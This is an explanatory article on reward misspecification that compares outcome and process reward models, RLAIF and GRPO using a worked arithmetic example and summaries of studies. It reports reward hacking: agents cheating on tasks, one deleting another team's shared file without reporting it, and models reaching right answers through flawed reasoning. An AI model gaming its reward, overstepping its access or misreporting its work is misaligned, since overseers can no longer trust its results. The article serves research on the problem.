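# Outcome reward models, process reward models, RLAIF and GRPO compared as answers to reward misspecification

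## What is reward misspecification, and which part of it does each method change?

Reward misspecification is a gap between what earns reward during an AI system's training and what its developers want. It arises in reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a score and shifts towards whatever scored well. Developers use this training to make language models more helpful and better at mathematics and writing code. Outcome reward models, process reward models, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) are often listed together as remedies, but they do different jobs.

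### How a score changes a language model

The policy is the language model being trained. In each round, it receives a prompt, such as a school arithmetic problem, and samples an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A scorer, which may be a person, a program or another model, gives the answer a numerical reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy so that answers with rewards above a baseline become more likely and answers with rewards below it become less likely. The difference between the reward and the baseline, called the advantage, sets the direction and size of the update. The update uses no other information about the answer's quality, so a bad answer with a high reward still becomes more likely.

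Many training runs also include a KL penalty, a charge for drifting away from a reference version of the policy. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write the usual objective as

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where x is the prompt, y the answer, r the reward, π_θ the policy and π_ref the reference copy. The second term grows when the policy often gives answers that the reference copy would rarely have given, and β sets the price of that drift. A high β keeps the policy close to where it started. It does nothing to correct r.

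### Four solutions to one problem

A small example will serve for the rest of the comparison. Ana buys 4 pens at 3 dollars each and pays with a 20-dollar note. Her change is 8 dollars. Suppose the policy produces these solutions:

| Solution | First step | Second step | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 × 3 = 12 | 20 − 12 = 8 | 8, correct |
| B | 20 ÷ 4 = 5 | 5 + 3 = 8 | 8, correct |
| C | 4 × 3 = 12 | 20 − 12 = 7 | 7, wrong |
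| D | 4 + 3 = 7 | 20 − 7 = 13 | 13, wrong |

A deserves full reward. B reaches the right number by luck, because dividing the note by the number of pens and adding the price is not a valid way to calculate change. If the price were 2 dollars, the same method would give 7, when the right change is 12. Training is meant to help the model solve new problems, so B deserves no reward for its reasoning, even though its answer would be enough for a developer who needed only this one number. Researchers measure this kind of failure with trace error, the share of solutions with a correct final answer that contain at least one wrong step. For A and B together, trace error is one half.

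C should get credit for its first step, which sets the problem up correctly, but not for its answer, which is wrong because of a subtraction error. D should get no credit for its answer or for its first step, which adds pens to dollars. D's second step is harder to mark because it subtracts correctly from a meaningless total, and anyone who marks steps needs a rule for such cases.

### When the reward and the goal come apart

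Wang and colleagues define a reward as misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the order in which the developers would rank the answers, even if it only scores two answers equally when the developers prefer one. Misspecification can lead to reward hacking, which is behaviour that raises the reward without achieving the intended goal, or at its expense. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a case at OpenAI. The company built a reward model to give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" persona, and this model happened to score outputs higher when they mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The policy learned to mention them. OpenAI then used those outputs to fine-tune new models, and the habit spread.

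Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea its first formal definition. Write J(π) for the average reward that a policy π earns. The proxy (the reward used in training) and the true reward form a hackable pair if there are two policies π and π′ with

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

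Going from π to π′ then looks like progress and is a step backwards.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic (proxy 1, true 1) above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen (proxy 0, true 2). A proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom is not hackable if the robot makes a fixed yes-or-no choice for each room. It becomes hackable if the robot can choose at random, because it then ranks cleaning just the attic half the time (proxy 0.5, true 0.5) above always cleaning just the kitchen (proxy 0, true 1).

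This is general. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all policies, including those that act at random, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if the two rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. The argument is short if policies can be mixed by tossing a weighted coin at the start to choose which one to follow throughout. Suppose a pair of rewards is unhackable and neither is constant across policies. Then some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both. Any other policy ties with one mixture of these two under the true reward and with one under the proxy. If the two mixtures differed, the mixture halfway between them would beat the policy under one reward and lose to it under the other, so the pair would be hackable. The mixtures must therefore match for every policy, which means the proxy ranks policies exactly as the true reward does.

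A language model samples its tokens, so the unfavourable case of this result applies to it, although a network of fixed size can express only some of the possible policies. The definition is also very strict, as Skalse and colleagues admit. Under it, a pair is hackable even if the only disagreement is over very good behaviour that the proxy undervalues and training would never find. For example, they note that a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change. They write that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking", and they advise restricting the available policies or limiting the optimisation, and checking the trained policy before deploying it. A KL penalty is one way to limit the optimisation.

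### More capable agents and flawed rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran experiments in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* to find out how often a flawed reward does real damage. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated settings (traffic control, COVID policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid), none of which involved language. They trained agents on each flawed reward, varied the size of the networks by two to four orders of magnitude, and tracked the true reward. The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell abruptly once the network passed a certain size.

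In one of the sudden cases, a car is joining a highway. The designers want short commutes, but the proxy measures average speed. Smaller neural networks learn to merge, which slows the other cars a little. Larger ones stop the car on the ramp. Average speed goes up because the many cars already on the highway no longer have to brake, but the passengers on the ramp are stuck. The precision of the controls also mattered. When Pan and colleagues gave traffic agents finer control over acceleration, the proxy reward stayed about level and the true reward dropped.

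Later evidence only partly supports the finding that more capable agents exploit a flawed reward more. Rogero, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in September 2026, finds that hacks have become more sophisticated as models improve, but that the evidence on frequency is mixed. An analysis by the coding company Cursor found more hacking in more capable models, except among OpenAI's GPT family. The benchmark ImpossibleBench found the same, except among Anthropic's Claude models. A third study, SpecBench, found less hacking in more capable models.

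Whatever the trend, the behaviour is common in current systems. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan opened a public record of its safety tests, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. One test measures how often AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) cheat to complete ordinary work. It covers 20 models and 25 scenarios, and Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. Some of the rates:

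| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

In one run, an agent had to free space in a build cache, a store of files shared by several software teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. Small differences in the table mean little, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 alone runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, but a gap between 1% and 60% is meaningful. The test covers finished agents, so it can't show which reward or training method produced a given rate, and a low rate is not evidence for any of the four methods. A low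 rate at one company also doesn't mean that the problem has a known solution. *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, which describes a model deliberately trained in environments open to reward hacks, states that the industry "lacks a general solution".

### Where the error enters

The pen problem shows three ways in which training can go wrong, and they call for different repairs.

The developers may score the wrong thing. If only the final number counts, B gets the same reward as A, however carefully the scorer reads that number. Wang and colleagues describe this as compression, in which a scorer discards most of what matters about an answer and so gives a valid proof and a fabricated one the same mark. Pan and colleagues sorted their nine flawed rewards by the type of mistake the designer had made. A reward can give the right quantities the wrong weights, use a different quantity to represent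 the same concept (speed instead of commute time), or measure the right quantity over too small an area. They found that wrong weights lowered the true reward in one of four cases and a substituted quantity in three of four. Nine cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that a designer should worry more about which quantity to use than about its exact weight.

The judge may also be wrong. Even if the developers ask for sound reasoning, the judge may skim C, see the familiar layout of A and pass it. That is a false positive, a bad answer that the scorer accepts. Rejecting A because it says "eight dollars" where the scorer expected "8" is a false negative. Occasional random errors mostly add noise, but if a judge makes the same error every time, such as favouring long answers, the policy can learn to exploit it. Judge errors also affect counts of reward hacks. The UK government's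 AI Security Institute used a language model to detect cheating for its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and it treats the resulting figures as lower bounds because the model may miss cases.

Finally, credit may go to the wrong part of the answer. C fails because of its last subtraction, but a single low score for the whole solution also makes "4 × 3 = 12" less likely. Working out which parts earned or lost the reward is called credit assignment. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, trace the problem to sparse rewards, because with one score per answer, every token before the last receives a reward of zero. This is not strictly misspecification, since the reward may rank whole answers perfectly. Over many samples, the correct multiplication will appear more often in right solutions than in wrong ones, so the mistaken blame tends to average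 out. More samples will not correct a reward that scores B as highly as A.

Some failures are outside the scope of these methods. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flawed rewards from poorly constrained environments, where the scoring may be reasonable but a bug lets the agent skip the challenge, though it acknowledges that the boundary is fuzzy. Some of the Riverraid agents found a bug that froze their plane at the start of the level while they kept collecting the survival reward, and the remedy in that case is to fix the simulator.

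### Three decisions, four methods

Setting up reinforcement learning for a language model means deciding what gets a score, who judges, and how scores become updates. Each of the four methods is an option for one of these decisions.

| Decision | Methods compared here | Other options |
|---|---|---|
| What gets a score? | Outcome reward model: the whole answer. Process reward model: each step | Hand-written measures, such as length or format |
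| Who judges? | RLAIF: a language model | People, or a program |
| How do scores become updates? | GRPO: compares several answers to one prompt | Older update rules, such as Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) |

An outcome reward model (ORM) is a learned model that gives a whole answer one score, usually its estimated chance of being correct. A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of the reasoning. Moving from an ORM to a PRM therefore changes what gets a score. It also affects credit assignment, because a good step and a bad step in the same answer can receive different scores.

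RLAIF changes the source of the judgments. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers and a reward model learns from their choices. In RLAIF, a language model prompted by the developers compares or scores the answers instead. Where a program can check the answer, developers may use a rule-based verifier, such as an exact-match check or a test suite. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Judging and scoring overlap somewhat, because an ORM or a PRM is itself a model that can misjudge. For these models, the judge is the source of the training labels.

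Because these decisions are separate, the methods can be combined. A team could use three of the four in one training run by having an AI judge mark every step in thousands of solutions, training a PRM on those marks, and updating the policy with GRPO. Pan, Liang and Lin also place the source of labels and the training algorithm on separate axes, and they observe that RLHF, RLAIF and RLVR differ mainly in what the reward means and much less in the structure of the algorithm. Asking whether a PRM is better than GRPO is therefore confused, because a PRM can change which solutions earn reward, while GRPO only uses the scores it is given. If a team adopts GRPO but keeps a reward that cannot distinguish A from B, it will still be training its policy to produce B.

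## What does an outcome reward model fix, and what does it miss?

An outcome reward depends on an answer's final result. Researchers use the name for a learned classifier, a preference model and a program. Whether the reward can separate solution A from solution B, which reaches the right change by a wrong method, depends on which of these produces the score.

### Three sources of an outcome score

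In the strict sense, only the classifier is an ORM. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, built one at OpenAI before the name existed. They wrote GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 school word problems much like Ana's pens, and trained the classifier in three steps:

1. They fine-tuned a language model, the generator, on the training problems for two passes. With more passes, its solutions became too similar to one another.
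2. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem and labelled each one correct or incorrect by its final number alone.
3. They trained a second language model for one pass to predict those labels.

Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, a textbook chapter, writes the loss for a solution of T tokens as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORM}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\,y\log p_t+(1-y)\log(1-p_t)\,\big]$$

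where y is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and p_t is the predicted chance of success after token t. A prediction of 0.9 costs 0.11 if the answer turns out right and 2.30 if it turns out wrong. The label belongs to the whole solution. Every token of A and B therefore has the target 1, and every token of C and D has the target 0, including C's correct "4 × 3 = 12".

The trained classifier can score that step more fairly than the label does. A and C both open with it and only A succeeds, so the loss for those two samples is lowest if the prediction at that point is 0.5. Over many samples, p_t comes to estimate how often solutions that begin this way succeed. Cobbe and colleagues also tried a classifier that made only one prediction, at the end of the solution. It learned faster at first but soon overfitted, and the token-by-token version overtook it. They suspect that the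 extra predictions lead the classifier to evaluate the reasoning instead of memorising answers.

The reward model in RLHF is a preference model. In each comparison, it gives the chosen answer a score r_c and the rejected one a score r_r, and the standard Bradley-Terry formula turns the gap between them into a probability:

$$P(\text{chosen beats rejected}) = \sigma(r_c-r_r)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_c-r_r)}},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}=-\log\sigma(r_c-r_r)$$

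If the chosen answer scores 2 points higher, the model's probability for that choice is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. The loss depends only on the gap, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change it. A high score therefore means "better than the alternatives" rather than "correct". Whether such a model ranks A above B depends on whether the people who made the choices read the working.

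The third source is a program that compares the final number with a stored answer, as in RLVR. The program also makes errors, but they don't come from training.

| | Correctness classifier | Preference model | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns from | Right and wrong labels | Choices between pairs | Nothing |
| Needs the stored answer to score a new solution | No | No | Yes |
| Treatment of A and B | Same training label | Depends on the judge | Same score |

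Researchers often use the term "ORM" for different things. Lambert points out that some researchers train on pairs of one right and one wrong answer and call the result an ORM, although the loss is that of a preference model. Others use "ORM" for the program that checks the answers. The difference matters when reading the evidence, because a learned classifier and the check that produced its labels can affect a policy quite differently.

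### What a learned classifier makes possible

A developer who uses an ORM doesn't have to write a formula for good reasoning, which removes one chance to reward the wrong quantity. Nobody has to mark individual steps either. The labels usually come from automatically checking the final answer, although people could supply them where no such check exists, as *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) notes.

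A trained classifier can also score solutions to a problem with no stored answer. This makes it possible to use best-of-N on new problems, which samples N solutions, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score. Cobbe and colleagues used 100 samples per test problem, which improved accuracy about as much as a model 30 times larger would have. The method gave no benefit when there were too few training problems, probably because the classifier memorised the answers.

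Some of this success may come from fairly shallow cues. A large generator paired with a small classifier did much better than a small generator paired with a large classifier. Cobbe and colleagues took this as a hint that the classifier often relies on "relatively coarse heuristics". They also acknowledged that some solutions labelled correct would contain flawed reasoning, but they did not measure how many.

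### The first careful comparison

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) compared training on final answers with training on reasoning, using GSM8K and a 70-billion-parameter model.

Some of their policies started from a model that had seen only five worked examples in its prompt (the few-shot start). Others started from a model fine-tuned on about 7,000 solutions written by people. Imitating written solutions teaches every step, so Uesato and colleagues count it as process-based. They then applied a simple form of reinforcement learning called expert iteration: sample many solutions, keep good ones, fine-tune on those and repeat. They chose what to keep in three ways:

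- by checking the final answer;
- by taking the solution with the highest ORM score out of 96;
- by building a solution step by step, each time taking the best of 96 candidate steps according to a PRM.

At test time, they sampled 96 solutions per problem and picked one by majority vote or with a reward model. For each policy, two people then looked for wrong steps in 200 solutions with correct answers.

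| Start | Reinforcement learning | Choice at test time | Trace error (range) | Final-answer error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot | Final answers | Majority vote | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) | 23.5% |
| Written solutions | None | Majority vote | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) | 22.3% |
| Few-shot | Final answers | ORM | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) | 16.6% |
| Few-shot | ORM | ORM | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) | 13.8% |
| Written solutions | None | ORM | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) | 14.8% |
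| Written solutions | Final answers | ORM | 3.7% (0.5–6.9) | 14.2% |
| Written solutions | ORM | ORM | 3.4% (0.0–6.8) | 12.7% |
| Written solutions | PRM | PRM | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) | 12.9% |

The outcome-based and process-based policies in the first two rows differ by only about one percentage point on final answers, even though the outcome-based policy learned from labels of a few tokens per question instead of full written solutions. Their reasoning differs far more. In one solution, the policy in the first row calculates that a man uses 6 face masks a day, writes that "there are 2 days in a day", and multiplies to get the correct answer, 12.

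Among policies that never trained on written solutions, rewarding final answers directly gave a trace error of 12.4% at best, even with an ORM's help at test time. Using the ORM as the training reward as well lowered this to 5.5%, with no human-written solutions beyond the five in the prompt. The ORM was therefore a better reward than the exact check that had supplied its labels. The policy trained with a PRM reached 3.8%. Fine-tuning on written solutions also helped greatly, since even training on final answers reached 3.7% afterward.

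The wide ranges in brackets show how much the two raters disagreed. The low end counts a solution as flawed only if both raters found an error, the high end counts it if either did, and the headline figure is the average. When both raters must agree, 12.4% falls to 2.1% and 5.5% falls to 2.6%, which reverses their order. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was only 0.34. Uesato and colleagues printed five randomly chosen solutions that had been marked as flawed, and they considered one of them correct because the annotator had objected to a blank line. The comparison in the first two rows is more reliable because final-answer training does worse on either count, so its direction is believable even though the exact sizes are not.

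This may not matter to a developer who needs only the final answer. Developers can also use the reward model's score to decide when the system should decline a question. With a policy fine-tuned on written solutions, letting the system skip the 30% of problems where its best solution scored lowest cut the final-answer error to about a fifth, whether the scores came from an ORM or a PRM.

### Why an ORM can be better than its labels

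Uesato and colleagues also compared the ORM's predictions with two sets of labels on the same solutions. The predictions matched the outcome labels it was trained on at 77% of steps, and matched human judgments of whether the reasoning was correct so far at 85%, even though the ORM was not trained on those judgments.

Part of this gap comes from how the labels are defined. C's first step has an outcome label of 0 and a step label of 1, so an ORM that correctly predicts a good chance of success there will agree with the human step label and disagree with the outcome label. The last step is a cleaner test because the two labels then differ only for solutions like B, which have a right answer but a wrong step. Even at that step, the ORM agreed more with the human labels. But the test set had only 162 solutions, and only those like B could show which label the ORM agreed with more at the last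 step.

Uesato and colleagues suggest that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than working out the final answer and checking it. An ORM trained on many examples of B's method failing at other prices will give B a low score, even though B's own label is 1. This works only if bad methods usually fail. Uesato and colleagues warn that the finding may be specific to mathematics, since elsewhere a bad process can improve the outcome. For example, manipulating users may raise the satisfaction they report.

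In a later test on harder problems, *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on the competition-level MATH dataset and again found that an ORM's predictions agreed more with a PRM's than with the final-answer labels. It then compared both models with human marks on step-by-step solutions from PRM800K, using a sample where guessing would score 50%. The ORM judged 64.3% of steps correctly and the PRM 80.4%, but the ORM was better at judging whole solutions, scoring 71.7% to the PRM's 63.5%. So an ORM learns to judge steps to some extent, but on hard problems it is much less accurate than a model trained to judge them.

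The reward model is also probably not responding to logic. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, found that deleting the problem statement from the input of several leading reward models barely changed their scores, while altering numbers or breaking the flow of the reasoning changed them a great deal. Without the question about pens, solution D (4 + 3 = 7, then 20 − 7 = 13) is as coherent as A. A scorer that mostly measures coherence would catch clumsier reasoning errors but miss a coherent solution to the wrong problem.

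### Miracle Steps

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, studied what happens when the reward comes straight from the final answer. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. People then examined its correct answers for bad reasoning and sorted the failures into six types:

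| Type | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Divides by x without checking that x is not zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Over-generalisation | Tests n = 1, 2 and 3, then declares a rule for every n | 21 |
| Miracle Steps | Writes the correct x = 1003 after confused working | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, and it happens to be | 18 |
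| Irrelevant error | Finds −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

Solution B is a numerical coincidence. Miracle Steps are stranger, because nothing in the working leads to the answer. To find its source, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without any reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 83% of problems with Miracle Steps, against 63% for the other types. Chance alone can't easily explain this, since answers to one of the tests can be any whole number from 0 to 999. The researchers think the model partly remembers answers from its original training data, though they describe the link as a correlation. If they are right, a final-answer reward gives recall the same score as a derivation, and training strengthens both.

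Larger models also reached correct answers through flawed reasoning. The team collected 32 problems that the small model had got right only by bad reasoning and gave them to leading models of 2025. The reasoning was flawed in 4 of 29 correct answers from GPT-5, 8 of 27 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 from Claude 4 Sonnet and 12 of 25 from o4-mini. The team chose problems likely to elicit flawed reasoning, so these rates don't apply to ordinary problems.

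To fix this, Mang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a marking scheme for each problem. They trained a small reward model to mark each solution from 0 to 10 using the scheme, then repeated the reinforcement learning with this mark as the reward. They tested both policies on AIME 2024, making 1,024 attempts at each competition problem. The policy trained on final answers reached the right answer at least once on 57.9% of problems, but with sound reasoning on only 26.7%. For the policy trained on marking schemes, the figures were 83.9% and 62.6%. Across the tests, Miracle Steps fell from 175 to 50, but irrelevant errors rose from 67 to 118, which the team attributes to longer and more detailed working.

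The new reward still gives one score to the whole answer, as an ORM does, but the score measures something different. Much of the blind spot therefore comes from the correctness label, and a developer can reduce it without scoring each step. However, the baseline here was an exact check, and the results of Uesato and colleagues suggest that a learned ORM would have filtered out some of the bad reasoning by itself.

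The size of the gain is also uncertain. Gemini wrote the marking schemes, supplied the marks that the reward model learned from, and judged the reasoning in the final test. Its verdicts agreed well with those of human experts, who found no bias towards the new policy. But Mang and colleagues ran no control in which Gemini gave marks without a scheme, so the benefit may come partly from learning from a stronger model. Of the correct answers that the reward model marked in its top range, 17.6% still had flawed reasoning.

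### When the score rises and quality falls

Errors like these do more harm as optimisation gets stronger, because a search for high scores also finds the answers that the scorer overrates. Researchers call this over-optimisation. Cobbe and colleagues saw it with best-of-N, where accuracy rose as they sampled more solutions per problem, up to 400, and then began to fall. They attributed the drop to wrong solutions that the classifier scored highly.

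Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured overoptimization in preference models. Human judgments would have cost too much, so a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model stood in for human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models on those labels. When they optimised a policy against a proxy, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

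Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original, which serves as a measure of distance. The gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

where α reflects the early gains and β how quickly the proxy's errors eat into them, with separate values for each method. Setting the slope to zero gives the peak. For best-of-N it comes at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the policy is no better than when it started. For reinforcement learning the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain is gone at about 2.7 times that distance.

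Random noise in the proxy can't produce this fall in the gold score. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same spread. Half of any rise in the proxy is then real improvement and half is noise, so the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls. The errors must therefore follow some other pattern, such as being larger among the unusual answers that optimisation reaches.

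Larger proxies and more training data raised the gold score, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation but peaked at nearly the same distance. In Pan and colleagues' simulations, by contrast, larger agents exploited flawed rewards more, but Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given distance. It worked like stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

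*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall in quality for methods that train on preferences directly, so removing the separate reward model does not prevent it. The pattern is not universal, however. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simple counterexample in which a proxy adds the same constant to every true score. The proxy is wrong about every answer but does no harm, because the ranking is unchanged. Depending on which answers the proxy overrates, quality may also improve throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. According to *Chasing the Tail* (2025), the proxy needs to be accurate among the best answers, because optimisation moves towards them. A reward model can have high average accuracy and still judge these answers poorly.

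Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. In their theory, answers have normally distributed quality, and optimisation means picking the best one that the data can identify. The best of m random draws improves only as √(2 log m). With M comparisons it is possible to rank about √(2M) answers, and a KL budget of K allows a search over roughly e^K. Whichever limit is tighter decides the result, so the achievable gain grows as

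$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

The budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the data. By this formula, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only about 40%. The team tested the dependence on data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The formula fitted far better than growth in proportion to M or √M, though plain log M fitted about equally well for the smallest proxy. They used best-of-N and a mathematical stand-in for reinforcement learning, leaving human preferences and actual policy training to future work.

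Retraining the reward model on new human feedback also slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the last, according to an analysis by Wolf and colleagues that Wang and colleagues describe in their survey.

Accuracy can also start to fall early in training. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning run on legal questions in which the proxy reward rose between steps 15 and 45 of 476 while accuracy on 84 separate test questions fell from 50% to 33%. On a larger test of 320 questions after training, the model got 141 wrong that it had answered correctly before, and only 4 right that it had previously got wrong. Its answers were 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon.

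## What do step-level scores add, and what do they cost?

Solution B's own training label is 1, so an ORM gives it a low score only if the training data also shows B's method failing on other problems. A PRM can learn from a label on the faulty step. Such labels are expensive because judging a step of hard mathematics takes skilled people, and one popular substitute again relies on checking final answers.

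### How a PRM learns

Developers first split each solution into steps, usually at line breaks. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, OpenAI trained its solution-writing model to put each step on a new line. People then labelled the steps in order. A step was positive if it was correct, reasonable in context and made progress, neutral if it was correct and reasonable but made no progress, and negative otherwise. The labellers stopped at the first negative step.

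Stopping there saves work and avoids the need to judge steps that build on a mistake, such as the second step of solution D. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) follows the same convention for this reason.

The PRM makes a prediction at the end of each labelled step. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PRM}}=-\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big[\,y_i\log p_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big]$$

where K is the number of labelled steps, y_i is 1 for an acceptable step and 0 for a bad one, and p_i is the predicted chance that step i is acceptable. The ORM loss has the same form, but there every token of a solution shares one target. Here each step has its own, so C's targets are 1 and then 0.

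The table applies this to the four pen solutions. The step scores are invented, but a well-trained PRM would produce something like them.

| Solution | Outcome label | Step labels | Step scores | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1, 1 | 0.97, 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| B | 1 | 0, none | 0.20, 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| C | 0 | 1, 0 | 0.97, 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| D | 0 | 0, none | 0.05, 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

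B now scores far below A, and C's correct multiplication gets credit. That credit doesn't change the best-of-N result, because C still scores below A, but it matters if the developer trains the policy on the step scores.

Catching B depends on what the labellers check. "20 ÷ 4 = 5" and "5 + 3 = 8" are both correct, so someone who checked only the arithmetic would pass both steps and give B the same labels as A. OpenAI's instructions guard against this by requiring a step to be reasonable as well as correct.

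### From step scores to one score

To choose between solutions, the developer has to combine each solution's step scores into a single number. The OpenAI team multiplied them. If each score is the chance that a step is right given that the earlier steps are right, the product is the chance that the whole solution is right.

Multiplying step scores also penalizes longer solutions. If every step scores 0.98, a 10-step solution scores 0.82 and a 50-step solution scores 0.36. A 10-step solution with one step at 0.5 and the rest at 0.98 scores 0.42, which is still higher than the 50-step solution. Some penalty is reasonable, since a longer argument has more places to go wrong. But if the PRM rarely scores even certainly correct steps above 0.98, thorough solutions lose points even when their extra steps add no risk of error.

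Taking the minimum avoids this, because both solutions with 0.98 at every step then score 0.98. But the minimum gives a solution with one doubtful step the same score as a solution with ten. In OpenAI's main test, the product led to 78.2% correct answers and the minimum to 77.6%, so the choice hardly mattered there. It could matter more for the much longer reasoning of current models.

### The OpenAI experiment

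The strongest early evidence for step labels comes from *Let's Verify Step by Step*, which collected and released PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 usable step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from the MATH dataset. The paper fine-tuned GPT-4 on these labels to make a PRM and, for comparison, trained an ORM on 100 solutions per problem, labelled by their final answers.

The test used 500 other MATH problems. For each one, the team sampled up to 1,860 solutions, used a reward model to pick the best, and checked its final answer. The PRM's choices were correct on 78.2% of problems. The ORM did only slightly better than a majority vote, and the PRM's lead over both grew with the number of samples. On the easiest problems, the ORM's accuracy, unlike the PRM's, slipped a little with more samples. Cobbe and colleagues had seen the same over-optimisation.

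The team also tried recent AP exams, which are advanced tests for American high-school students, and the AMC, a mathematics competition. GPT-4 could not have seen these exams in training. The team used 100 samples per question.

| Exam | Questions | PRM | ORM | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
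| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

The PRM answers about 21 more questions correctly than the ORM overall. On the AMC the gap is only three or four questions, so these results are weak evidence about the hardest problems. The ORM also scored below a simple majority vote on all three AP exams.

The two large reward models did not learn from comparable data. The ORM's training set was about ten times larger and shared no solutions with PRM800K, which consisted mostly of wrong solutions that had fooled an earlier PRM. The team therefore ran a smaller and fairer comparison, in which the large PRM took the place of the human labellers. It labelled the same solutions in three ways:

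- step by step, up to the first mistake;
- as a whole, with a pass only if every step was acceptable;
- by the final answer alone.

Reward models trained on step labels did best at every dataset size. Those trained on whole-solution labels from the large PRM also clearly beat those trained on final answers. So step labels seem to help both by marking solutions like B as wrong, which a careful judge of whole solutions can also do, and by showing where the error is.

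Knowing which step failed first is most useful on hard problems. If 19 of every 20 solutions to a problem fail, learning that another one failed gives only 0.07 bits of information. If that solution has eight steps, learning which one failed first can add up to 3 bits.

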